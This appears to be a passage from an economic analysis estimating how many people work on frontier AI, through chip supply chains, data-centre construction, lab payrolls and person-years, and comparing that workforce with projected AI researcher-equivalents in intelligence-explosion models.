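Dividing staff between products by revenue is convenient, but it can overstate the number working on AI, because Nvidia's gaming chips sell for far less than its data centre chips and still take a lot of engineers to design. If a quarter of Nvidia's researchers worked on products other than AI, rather than the tenth estimated from revenue, the number counted towards frontier AI would be 9,300 instead of 11,160.

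OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and the other half for serving users, according to Epoch AI. If the other labs did the same, counting only the work that went into developing models cuts the total in half again, to about 26,000.

The labs' share is likely to change quickly. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples, so their combined share doubles in about two and a half years. By this method, thousands more people at TSMC would then count as part of the frontier workforce, even if their jobs had not changed.

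### Assembling servers and building data centres

After TSMC and the memory makers finish the chips, contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Wistron assemble them into servers. Foxconn employs several hundred thousand people, but most of them make phones and other electronics, and the company doesn't say how many build AI servers.

Spending gives a very rough estimate of the number of assembly workers. If assembly labour costs between 0.5% and 1% of Nvidia's $194 billion in data centre sales, and each worker costs $20,000 a year, it would pay for about 49,000 to 97,000 people. The frontier labs' 40% share would be about 19,000 to 39,000.

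Construction labor is easier to estimate from electrical capacity. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that more than 6,000 people were working on the Stargate site in Abilene, which will have a capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. If an average of 5,000 people work there for two years, the site will take 10,000 person-years, or about 8,300 per gigawatt. If the five labs in Epoch AI's estimates all had OpenAI's ratio of power to computing, they would have had about 6.7 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If they added two-thirds of this during the year, as OpenAI did, the new capacity took roughly 37,000 person-years to build.

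Running a data centre takes far fewer people. At a guess of 500 to 1,500 staff per gigawatt, the labs' 6.7 gigawatts would need 3,000 to 10,000. Assembly, construction and operation together would then add about 60,000 to 86,000 people, more than the chip companies' 53,000. Few of these added workers are researchers, but they are a large share of the people whose labour goes into frontier AI.

NVIDIA, which sells AI hardware, forecasts that building and operating AI infrastructure in the United States could create opportunities for "hundreds of thousands of skilled craft workers" in the coming years. It lists electricians, pipefitters, welders and ironworkers among the trades that data centres need. The forecast covers future work across all AI, so it doesn't conflict with the lower numbers here.

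Whether construction workers count depends on the definition. In January 2025 the US Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) defined AI hardware work as skilled work at any stage of the computer hardware supply chain. The definition covers engineers and technicians in data centres, as well as people who design, make, assemble, test and package chips. It excludes jobs that need no higher education or specialised training, because the CEA wanted to know whether American colleges were training enough people for the industry.

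The CEA left out two large groups whose work AI depends on. The US electric power industry employed 412,000 people in 2024, up from 381,000 in 2020, and non-residential building construction employed 923,000, up from 798,000. Together they employed 1.34 million people, more than two and a half times as many as all the chip companies in the table. The CEA acknowledged that data centres could not run without these two groups, but pointed out that power stations and buildings are general infrastructure, not built specifically for AI.

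The CEA also had a practical reason for leaving out electricians and builders. It counted degrees rather than jobs, classifying 154 of 2,320 fields of study as relevant to AI, and many of these workers have no degree, so the method could not have counted them properly. Because it counted degrees, the CEA also does not provide a headcount of AI hardware workers. Its list of relevant fields includes solar energy technology and welding engineering technology, so a graduate in either field is part of the potential AI workforce, while an experienced welder without a degree who is building a data centre is not.

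The exclusion makes a very large difference to a count that includes everyone, but a much smaller one to an apportioned count. US data centres used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, which corresponds to about 18,000 of the 412,000 power workers. If AI used a quarter of that electricity and the frontier labs used 40% of AI's part, about 1,800 workers would be credited to frontier AI. Data centres' share of electricity could rise to between 6.7% and 12% by 2028, according to a forecast quoted by the CEA. At 12%, with the other two shares unchanged, the number would be about 5,000.

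### Design work does not shrink with the number of customers

Apportionment works well for factory and construction labour. If the frontier labs bought half as many chips, TSMC would need fewer technicians to make them, and builders would need fewer electricians to install them. It works badly for design, because NextChipAI's engineers had to finish the whole design before TSMC could make the first 36 prototypes, and making 36,000 chips would have required the same design work.

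Suppose a chip takes 1,000 engineers to design, and making every 100 chips a year takes one factory worker. If a lab buys 100,000 of the million chips sold each year, its proportional share of the workforce is 100 engineers and 1,000 factory workers, or 1,100 people. But if the lab were the only customer, it would still need all 1,000 engineers as well as its 1,000 factory workers. The lab therefore depends on the work of 2,000 people, nearly twice its proportional share.

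The table includes only 40% of the roughly 54,000 researchers working on AI hardware, or 21,500. If frontier labs depend on all 54,000, and the other staff still count in proportion to use, the total rises from 53,000 to about 85,000, and Nvidia's part rises from 15,100 to about 32,000.

Even this estimate may be too low, because AI chips share much of their technology with other products. TSMC's engineers develop a new manufacturing process once and then use it for both phone chips and AI processors, so the labs rely on all of that research, not just the 20% that matches AI's share of revenue. Counting every researcher in the table in full would bring the total to about 182,000.

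That number, by contrast, is too high, partly because it counts duplicated work. The labs benefit when SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron compete on price, but they do not need three separate teams to invent high-bandwidth memory. It also includes AMD engineers who design processors for games consoles and Broadcom employees who write software for banks.

If frontier labs, banks and carmakers each counted all of Nvidia's researchers, a total for the economy would include each researcher three times. Dividing the researchers among customers avoids this, since the shares add up to the real number of people. This makes it the better way to measure how much of the world's labour goes into frontier AI, while the full count is better for measuring how much work the labs would have to replace if nobody else bought the chips.

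Another approach is to count only the people who would have no work if the frontier labs stopped buying. Nvidia would still have other customers and would probably keep most of its designers. The loss would fall mainly on production and support staff, who make up about 31,000 of the 53,000. A reasonable estimate for the same companies could therefore be 31,000, 53,000 or 85,000 people, depending on how one counts design work.

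A single figure of 40% also leaves out large differences between chips. Amazon's largest Trainium site, in Indiana, had the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counts that capacity as part of Anthropic's supply. If Anthropic is by far the main user of Trainium, most of the engineers who design it should count towards frontier AI. For an AMD processor that many smaller companies use, the right share could be well below 40%.

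Timing makes design work even harder to apportion. Nvidia announced the Blackwell chips that trained GPT-6 Astra in March 2024, when it had about 30,000 employees. It now has 42,000, many of whom are designing chips that no lab has used yet. This hardly affects an annual count, because each year's engineers prepare the next generation of chips. But if AI reaches the general AI research threshold before the chips now being designed go into service, some of their designers will have contributed nothing to the models that crossed it.

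## Turning headcounts into research effort

People working on frontier models contribute different amounts of research. Some spend one day a week on it, some joined last month, and some are solving a problem that a rival lab has already solved. To account for this, economists estimate research effort either by adding up working time or by dividing spending by a wage. Adding up the working time of the labs' 7,000 to 16,000 direct contributors gives very roughly 16,000 to 37,000 person-years so far. Dividing AI companies' spending by a wage gives numbers so large that they are a poor guide to how many people are at work.

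Converting names into working time can shrink a count a great deal. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the labour behind four models from author lists. For most of the models, they assumed that a typical contributor spent about 20% of full time on the project, with a plausible range of 5% to 80%. On that assumption, the 284 people OpenAI credited on GPT-4 would be equivalent to about 57 full-time workers, with a range of 14 to 227. For Google's first Gemini Ultra model, they assumed only about 1% each for 428 people listed as "contributors", and still thought their total might be too high. At 20% each, the more than 3,000 people credited on Gemini 2.5 would be equivalent to about 600 full-time workers.

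### Effective researchers

Author lists rarely go back far enough to show how research effort has changed over decades, but budgets often do. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, therefore measured effort in effective researchers:

effective researchers = research and development spending ÷ wage of a skilled worker

The wage is the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, and the number of effective researchers is the number of people a research budget could hire at that wage. If the wage is $120,000, a company that spends $12 million a year on research has 100 effective researchers, even if it employs only 60 people and spends the rest on equipment.

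Dividing research spending by the wage stops a general pay rise from looking like an increase in research. It also gives better-paid people more weight, which Bloom and colleagues considered an advantage. If a company hires the most able people first and pays later recruits less, its number of effective researchers grows more slowly than its headcount.

They used the measure to test a common assumption in economics, that a constant number of researchers can keep a technology improving at a constant percentage rate. In their framework:

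growth rate = research productivity × effective researchers

Bloom and colleagues' best example was computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since 1971, or grown roughly 35% a year. They collected the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers and found that the number of effective researchers had risen 18-fold by 2014. Since the pace of improvement had held steady, research productivity must have fallen by the same factor, or about 6.8% a year. The version published in the *American Economic Review* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) also gives a figure of more than 18.

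The 18-fold increase depends on whose research counts, just as estimates of the AI workforce do. Many chip companies also work on other things, so Bloom and colleagues tried weighting each company's research by the share of its patents that were in semiconductors. For Intel, that share was 75% in 1970 and 8% by 2010. The weighting reduced the increase to 8-fold, while a broader definition raised it to 26-fold. The increase for Intel alone was 347-fold, but Intel started from a small base, with only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

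Some economists dispute that research became less productive. An essay published by the OECD points out that constant research on crops has produced constant absolute gains in yield. The percentage gain shrinks each year only because the same number of extra bushels is added to a higher yield.

For chips, research productivity rose or fell depending on the unit used to measure it. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, a roughly three-million-fold increase. Measured by the number of transistors added each year, an effective researcher in 2014 achieved about 165,000 times as much as one in 1971, but measured by the number of doublings, one-eighteenth as much.

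*Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an article in the innovation research newsletter What's New Under the Sun, gives a practical reason to prefer percentages. People expect computers to keep doubling in speed, so it is useful to know how much work each doubling takes. The article also acknowledges that chip researchers have goals besides density, but for productivity to have stayed constant, the share of research devoted to density would have had to fall from 100% to about 5%, which seems unlikely.

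### Tamay Besiroglu's count of machine-learning authors

Tamay Besiroglu did a similar analysis of machine learning in a 2020 master's thesis. He measured effort by the number of people publishing papers in a field, and progress by results on standard tests, such as how accurately a program classifies a fixed set of images. Computer vision alone had 56 such measures. According to What's New Under the Sun, the number of researchers in that field rose about tenfold, but progress did not speed up. Besiroglu found the same pattern in natural language processing and in machine learning on graphs, which are networks of linked items.

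These results describe the field before ChatGPT. The method counts authors, so it ignores how long each person worked. Tests with a maximum score also make late progress look slow, since going from 98% to 99% adds only one point but halves the number of errors. Computers became much faster over the same years, too, so any progress was not due to the authors alone.

Besiroglu returned to the subject in a 2024 survey with Ege Erdil and Anson Ho, which compared statistical methods for estimating how research effort turns into new ideas and used software as one of its examples. Repeating the original author count for frontier AI would be difficult now because the labs publish less of their work. According to *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu have instead estimated the number of employees at frontier companies over time. Their method doesn't rely on publications,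 but it counts salespeople along with researchers unless someone separates them.

### Anthropic's payroll in the first half of 2026

Anthropic's stock-listing documents allow the spending measure to be tried on a frontier lab. EconoTimes reports that the company's personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, 486% more than a year earlier, so the figure for the first half of 2025 must have been about $538 million. If Anthropic grew smoothly from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, it had an average of about 1,220 in the first half of 2025 and 3,270 in the first half of 2026. Spending on staff therefore grew 5.9-fold while their number grew 2.7-fold, raising the cost of one person-year from about $885,000 to $1.93 million.

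Most of the difference came from stock-based pay, which rose by $1.9 billion, while cash pay rose by $510 million. Sacra, an investment research company, reports in its profile *Anthropic* that investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026. At the later valuation, granting an employee the same fraction of the company for the same work costs almost 16 times as much.

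Cash pay was probably a better guide to the number of people. EconoTimes does not report cash pay for 2025, but if it made up half of that year's $538 million, it rose 2.9-fold, close to the growth in staff.

The cost per employee also depends on the date of the headcount. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) gives a cost of over $100,000 per person per month. Dividing Anthropic's expenses for the first half of the year by September's 5,300 employees gives about $99,000 a month. But Anthropic had far fewer employees in the first half, and dividing by the average headcount for that period gives $161,000.

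The table below converts Anthropic's spending into effective researchers. It doubles the half-year figures to get an annual rate and uses an assumed skilled wage of $120,000.

| Spending included | Annual rate | Effective researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | $6.3 billion | 52,500 |
| Personnel and half of computing | $15.2 billion | 127,000 |
| Personnel and all computing | $24.2 billion | 202,000 |

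Even the lowest figure is 16 times the company's average staff of 3,270, and many of those people were not researchers. Anthropic's employees may well be more productive than the average graduate, but it is hard to believe that all of them, including sales staff, do the work of 16 average graduates. Their pay also reflects competition between labs for a small number of candidates. In June 2025 Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. By this measure, one such bonus would equal a year of work by more than 800 effective researchers.

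Using Anthropic's own average pay as the wage would solve this problem but make the calculation circular. Dividing $6.3 billion by $1.93 million gives 3,270, the headcount used to calculate that average. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's staff pay, about $1 billion for August to December 2025, can't serve as an independent check on staff numbers either, because Epoch AI derived it partly from them.

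Bloom and colleagues could measure research effort by spending because they compared periods decades apart and studied mostly established companies. Over a single year in which a lab's valuation rises sharply, working time is a much better measure of its human effort.

### What labs spend on people and computing

Spending is still useful for showing how labs divide their money between people and machines. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly three times its personnel expenses, so people accounted for 26% of the two combined. Cottier and colleagues had estimated that research staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, or about a fifth to a third without shares. It would be easy to conclude that labour's share has fallen, but the two calculations cover different things:

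| | Cottier and colleagues | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development of one model | The whole company |
| People | Researchers, engineers and managers on the project | All staff, including sales |
| Computing | Experiments, training and testing | Also includes serving customers |
| Cost of hardware | Value the hardware loses during use, plus electricity | Anthropic's expenses, including rented capacity |
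| Labour's share | 29–49% | 26% |

A rough adjustment removes much of the gap. If half of Anthropic's computing spending goes to research and training, as at OpenAI in 2025, that half is about $4.5 billion. If direct contributors receive 40% of total pay, in line with their estimated share of staff, they cost $1.3 billion, or 22% of the combined spending on their pay and this computing. If they earn more than their colleagues and receive 60%, they cost $1.9 billion, or 30%.

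The price of computing needs adjusting as well. Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice those based on the cost of owning the hardware. Halving Anthropic's research computing bill to allow for this would put labour's share at 36% to 46%, well within the older range. The evidence is therefore too weak to show that labour's share of research costs has fallen.

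Cottier and colleagues also found no clear decline in labour's share between earlier models. It changed little from GPT-3 to GPT-4, as the cost of hardware rose from $4 million to $90 million and the number of credited contributors rose from 25 to 284. They warned against projecting the share forward from only four models.

An earlier comparison of spending at Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai doesn't settle the question, because Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

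Spending on computing can also mislead when prices change. Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year, according to Sacra. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that about $5 billion of this was for capacity at short notice, which cost significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. Computing power would therefore have grown less than spending, and customers, rather than researchers, probably used much of the increase.

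### Adding up person-years

Working time is harder to observe than spending, but a simple formula gives a reasonable estimate for a company that has grown steadily. If staff numbers grow at a continuous rate g per year and have now reached N, then t years ago the company had N × e^(−gt) employees. Adding up all the past years gives:

total person-years ≈ N ÷ g

For Anthropic, g is the natural logarithm of 5,300 ÷ 940, divided by 1.75 years, or about 0.99. Because growth compounds continuously, a rate of 0.99 means that staff multiply by about 2.7 every year, rather than growing by 99%.

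The work done between the end of 2024 and September 2026 is the difference between the totals at those two dates, which is (5,300 − 940) ÷ 0.99, or about 4,400 person-years. If Anthropic had instead added the same number of people every month, the figure would be about 5,500, because more of them would have arrived early.

Over Anthropic's whole history, the formula gives 5,300 ÷ 0.99, or about 5,350 person-years. The company's earlier headcounts lead to a similar total. It had 85 people at the start of 2023, about 300 a year later and 940 at the end of 2024, which comes to roughly 730 person-years over those two years. Allowing another 80 for 2021 and 2022 brings the total to about 5,200, about 3% below the formula's result. The formula also handles turnover well, since people who left were part of the headcount while they worked there.

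At this rate, Anthropic's staff doubles every eight or nine months, so half of all the work ever done there took place within the latest doubling period. The same is true of any group that has grown at a constant rate.

Applying the formula to direct contributors at all the labs requires a growth rate for researchers, which is probably lower than the rate for total staff. OpenAI went from about 770 employees in November 2023 to 4,500 in March 2026, a g of 0.76, but many of the new jobs were in sales. By the earlier rough estimate, Anthropic's researchers grew from 470 to 993 in 21 months, a g of 0.43. The table shows how much the rate matters for a workforce of 7,000 to 16,000.

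| Growth rate (g) | Time to double | Person-years so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (Anthropic's total staff) | 8 months | 7,000–16,000 |
| 0.43 (rough rate for its researchers) | 19 months | 16,000–37,000 |
| 0.23 (slower growth, for comparison) | 3 years | 30,000–70,000 |

The middle row is the most plausible, but the true total could be higher because Google DeepMind is much older than Anthropic and its research staff may have grown more slowly. The formula also fails for a lab that has stopped growing, because dividing by a growth rate near zero gives a total that is far too large. For such a lab, one can multiply the staff by the number of years instead.

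Fast growth also means that many staff are new. Suppose a recruit's productivity rises steadily from zero to full over six months. At Anthropic's growth rate, the company would lose about a fifth of its working time, so its 4,400 person-years would be worth about 3,500 from experienced staff. At the slower growth rate for researchers, the loss would be about a tenth. Neither figure includes the time experienced colleagues spend training recruits.

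### When some researchers achieve far more than others

Experienced people are not all equally productive. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley studied how many papers and patents scientists produced at several research laboratories. A few produced many times as much as a typical colleague. The numbers roughly followed a lognormal distribution, which results from multiplying many independent factors together.

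Shockley's explanation was that a scientist has to do several things well to publish a paper, such as choosing a good problem, recognising a useful result and writing it up. If one person is 50% better than another at each of eight steps, their output will be about 26 times as high (1.5 to the eighth power). Papers and patents are a poor measure of what someone contributes to a team, so the real differences may be smaller or larger. But the explanation fits AI research fairly well, since a clever idea is of little use to someone who can't get the code to run.

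Because researchers differ in productivity, the size of a workforce depends on which researcher is used as the unit. If we assume, without having measured it, that productivity in a workforce of 10,000 is lognormal with a standard deviation of 1 on the natural-log scale, the most productive 10% account for about 39% of the output.

| Unit | Size of the same workforce |
|---|---|
| Average researcher | 10,000 |
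| Median researcher | 16,500 |
| Researcher at the threshold of the top 1% | 1,600 |

A few very productive people pull the average above the median. Someone at the threshold of the top 1% produces about ten times as much as the median researcher and six times as much as the average one. For comparisons with AI systems "equivalent to top researchers", the size of this workforce is therefore closer to 1,600 than to 10,000.

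The shape of the distribution matters most when estimating how much the very best people contribute. Under Coelho's 80–20 split, about 80 people out of 10,000 do half the work if output follows a Pareto distribution, compared with about 460 if it follows a lognormal one. The labs do not publish data on individual output that could show which distribution is closer to the truth.

Hiring also changes the average ability of a lab's researchers. If a lab has already recruited the strongest candidates, doubling its staff will less than double its output, even if nobody duplicates anyone else's work. Wages reflect some of this difference in ability, which is why Bloom and colleagues preferred spending to headcounts. Wages are a much less reliable guide at a lab where everyone's pay rises with the share price.

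### Duplicated work

Two teams can work equally hard but produce only one discovery between them, because both find the same thing. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. In a recent example from AI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI released reports within days of each other in January 2025 on how they had used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. OpenAI had released a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning the previous September, but had not published the details of its method.

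Economists usually represent the effect with an exponent:

research output ∝ S^λ

Here S is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. When λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the output. When λ is lower, output less than doubles because some of the additional work overlaps with what others are doing or brings smaller returns for another reason.

| λ | Output after doubling the researchers | Researchers needed to double output |
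|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times as many |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 2.5 times as many |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 4.0 times as many |

Bloom and colleagues used an exponent of 1 in their main results and 0.75 as a check. With 0.75, the 18-fold rise in chip research becomes an 8.7-fold rise in useful effort, and with 0.5 it becomes 4.2-fold. Both are still large increases, yet the pace of improvement did not change, so duplication alone does not explain the result.

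Researchers have not agreed on a value for λ. Bloom and colleagues say it could exceed 1, because researchers can learn from one another. They also suggest that it may be lower over short periods, since a field that suddenly doubles in size has little time to find new problems for everyone. Frontier labs have been growing fast enough for this to be a concern. A λ estimated from headcounts should be lower than one estimated from spending, since wages already reflect some of the difference in talent. Applying the headcount value to spending data would count that difference twice.

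The formula describes how research effort changes when a workforce changes size, so it is not a way to shrink a single headcount. With a λ of 0.75, it gives 10,000 people 1,000 times the research effort of one person working alone, though economists do not estimate λ from research fields with one member. The result does not mean that 9,000 of the people are redundant.

A direct estimate of the overlap between labs is more useful for that purpose. Suppose four labs have 2,500 researchers each, and half of each lab's work duplicates the others'. The separate halves add up to 5,000 people's work, and the shared half, counted once, adds 1,250, so the 10,000 researchers produce 6,250 people's worth of distinct results. The one-half overlap is a guess, and secrecy between the labs probably increases the actual overlap.

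Together, these adjustments can put research effort far below the headcount. For 10,000 full-time researchers, subtracting one-tenth for inexperience leaves 9,000, and removing the overlap leaves about 5,600. That is equivalent to only about 900 researchers at the threshold of the top 1%.

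## Comparing the human workforce with AI labour

When AI systems reach the general AI research threshold, one frontier lab could probably run the equivalent of millions of researchers. That would be hundreds of times the 7,000 to 16,000 people who now work directly on frontier models, but perhaps only a few times CSET's figure of 519,000 American AI developers. Some researchers expect the extra labour to set off an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress happen in months.

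Their argument has four steps. A fairly small group of people produces today's progress. Expert-level AI systems could supply far more labour than that group. More labour speeds up research. Because AI research produces better AI, each advance enlarges the workforce again, so progress keeps accelerating. The human headcount mainly affects the size of the first jump in labour. Later progress depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find and on what research needs besides researchers.

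### Shulman's hundreds of millions

Shulman made an early version of this argument in his 2023 interview with Patel. He put the human workforce at tens of thousands and estimated the AI workforce from the supply of chips. Existing factories could make tens of millions of advanced GPUs a year, and he supposed that each could run one AI system as capable as a person. The system could work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as an employee. It would also have read far more than any human and would match the best people in the field. He thought each GPU might therefore do the work of 40 or more existing workers. Ten million GPUs would then do the work of 400 million people, taking the workforce from "tens of thousands to hundreds of millions".

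Longer hours account for a factor of four, so the remaining factor of ten is a judgement about ability. The estimate also assumes that one GPU is enough for one worker and that every new GPU does research.

Shulman used the chip history that Bloom and colleagues had studied to argue that a larger AI workforce would keep accelerating progress, rather than speed it up only once. By his figures, chip performance doubled about 20 times while the research workforce doubled just over four times. Keeping up the pace therefore took only about 16% more researchers for each doubling of performance. But if the researchers are computer programs, each doubling of performance also doubles their number. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. The next needs 1.16 times as much work from twice as many workers, so it takes about seven months, and the one after that takes about four.

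Shulman thought much of the acceleration from this process would come before AI could do everything a researcher does. If AI raised researchers' productivity by 50% to 100%, he suggested, software progress might double the value of a given amount of computing power every four months instead of every eight. The resulting models would then help researchers even more.

### How many researchers the chips could run

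Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, made a more careful estimate based on tokens. They divided the number of tokens a lab can generate in a day by the number that corresponds to one day of a researcher's work. This gives a number of researcher-equivalents. One researcher-equivalent is enough AI output to replace one human researcher over the same period.

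OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 (10 trillion) tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 (500,000) tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as a researcher's workday. The calculation is then:

10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7, or 20 million researcher-equivalents

The estimate allows for a tenfold error in either direction in the number of tokens per researcher-day. OpenAI could run 2 million researcher-equivalents if each used 5 million tokens a day, or 200 million if each used 50,000.

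That range covers only one source of error. The estimate also assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's models, and that OpenAI would use all its capacity for running models on research, although much of that capacity now serves customers. If OpenAI gave research a tenth of that capacity, the central estimate would fall to 2 million. If expert-level work also took ten times as many tokens, it would fall to 200,000. These figures cover only OpenAI, which had about 28% of the computing power of the five largest labs at the end of 2025, so if all five used their chips in the same way, they could together run about 70 million researcher-equivalents.

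Chan and colleagues took their method from an October 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, so the two results are not independent. Epoch AI's median estimate was 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It estimated that GPT-5 was generating about 19 trillion tokens a day and converted these into human work in two ways. One used the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, and the other used the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person an hour.

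| Method | Tokens per human workday | AI workers at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, speed of thought | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 million to 24 million |
| Chan and colleagues, AI research tasks | 500,000 | 20 million |
| Computing power of the human brain | Not used | About 100,000 |

Epoch AI gives the last row as an example of an older approach. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, OpenAI's chips could match only about 100,000 brains. Estimates for the same company therefore differ by a factor of about 800 depending on the method.

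Epoch AI's estimate applies only to tasks that AI can already do, and Chan and colleagues' estimate applies only to future systems that have reached expert level, so none of these figures means that OpenAI could replace millions of employees today.

### Dividing by the human count

The table below divides the AI estimates by four counts of the human workforce. The second row adds the academic research, open-source development and design of training tasks that earlier estimates credited to frontier AI. That row mixes headcounts with full-time equivalents, so it is especially rough.

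| Human workforce | People | Chan and colleagues, 20 million | Their low estimate, 2 million | Epoch AI, 7 million | Its low estimate, 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contributors at the labs | 7,000–16,000 | 1,250–2,900 | 125–290 | 440–1,000 | 25–57 |
| Labs plus outside research effort | 11,000–62,000 | 320–1,800 | 32–180 | 110–640 | 6–36 |
| American AI developers | 519,000 | 40 | 4 | 13 | 0.8 |
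| AI authors and inventors worldwide | About 1 million | 20 | 2 | 7 | 0.4 |

AI labour could be anywhere from less than half the size of the human workforce to nearly 3,000 times its size, depending on the row and column. Counting all American AI developers instead of the labs' direct contributors lowers the ratio by a factor of 32 to 74. The estimates of AI labour are even less certain, since Chan and colleagues' high figure is 100 times their low one.

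The first two rows are the better comparison for frontier research. Most of the 519,000 developers don't work on frontier models, so a lab doesn't have to match them to speed up its own research. But even these rows compare one company's AI systems with the staff of several labs. If direct contributors make up 20% to 40% of OpenAI's staff, it probably has between 900 and 3,200 of them. Adding 20 million researcher-equivalents would increase that number at least 6,000-fold.

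### Limited computing power for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If AI systems expanded a lab's research workforce 2,000-fold while its experimental compute stayed the same, most of the new researchers might be unable to run experiments. The AI systems would also need chips to run on.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can make up for scarce computing power. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how computing power per employee changed as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ), which is the percentage change in the ratio of computing power to labour when their relative price changes by 1%.

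If σ is above 1, a lab with a fixed number of chips can still make progress by adding researchers, who might design experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, the number of chips eventually limits progress, however many researchers the lab adds. In that case, software alone could cause an explosion only if ideas became easier to find as the technology improved. If they did, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

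Their estimate of σ depended on how they measured computing. It was 2.58 when they used raw computing power and −0.10 when they counted experiments close to the size of the largest models. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs shifted their spending towards it, as one would expect if it can replace labour. But the largest models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive, and labs shifted their spending towards such experiments too, which makes sense if researchers cannot do without them.

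The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was one-third of training computing at every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption effectively holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments, which is one of the things they wanted to study. Their staff figures also don't separate researchers from other employees.

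Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, worked through a case in which σ is about 0.83, so that computing power is a limit but not an immediate one. If labour (L) and experimental compute (C) have equal weight, and both are 1 today, the formula is:

research effort = (½ L^−0.2 + ½ C^−0.2)^−5

As L grows, its term shrinks towards zero, and research effort approaches 2^5, or 32. Even with unlimited AI researchers, software progress would be only about 30 times as fast as today.

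Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, considered a case with no upper limit. They estimated that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research effort, which means that effort rises with roughly the cube root of labour. Both formulas can be applied to the ratios calculated above, ignoring duplicated work:

| Increase in research labour | Speed-up, Davidson's formula | Speed-up, cube root |
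|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |
| 40-fold | 4.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 200-fold | 7.2 times | 5.8 times |
| 2,000-fold | 12 times | 13 times |

If computing power is fixed, the choice of human count changes the estimated speed of progress much less than it changes the estimated increase in labour. A 2,000-fold increase in labour is 50 times as large as a 40-fold one, but it produces only about three or four times the speed. A 12-fold speed-up would still be a radical change, since labs would make a year's progress in a month.

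One reader pointed out that the ratio of labour to computing power in AI has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this persuasive and concluded that the formula above is probably too pessimistic, though this is less clear if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* adds that better algorithms have in the past reduced the computing power experiments need, so the same chips could run more of them.

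That reply also has a weakness. Chan and colleagues note that better algorithms improve training as well as experiments. If labs use the gain to train larger models, experiments near the new frontier need as much compute as before. The reply's strength therefore depends largely on whether researchers can predict from small experiments what will work in large models. They already do this for some questions, but nobody knows how far the method extends.

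### Diminishing returns

Even with enough chips, each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Ho and Whitfill measured this with the returns to research, r. Doubling research input multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, so if r is 1, efficiency also doubles. In a fully automated lab, doubling efficiency allows twice as many AI researchers to run on the same chips. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1, because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the work, and gradually slows if r is below 1.

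Estimates of r based on the number of published papers in three fields have central values between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1, while the intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning start at 0.73 or lower.

Chan and colleagues used these results to estimate how quickly progress might accelerate. The growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to A^(λ − β), where λ measures how much extra researchers help, β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ ÷ β is the returns to research. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the exponent is 0.39 and each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the current doubling time for training efficiency, nine doublings would take 17 months.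 Software would then be improving more than ten times as fast as today.

This calculation starts from the present pace of progress and includes no initial jump from thousands of researchers to millions, so the human headcount does not affect it.

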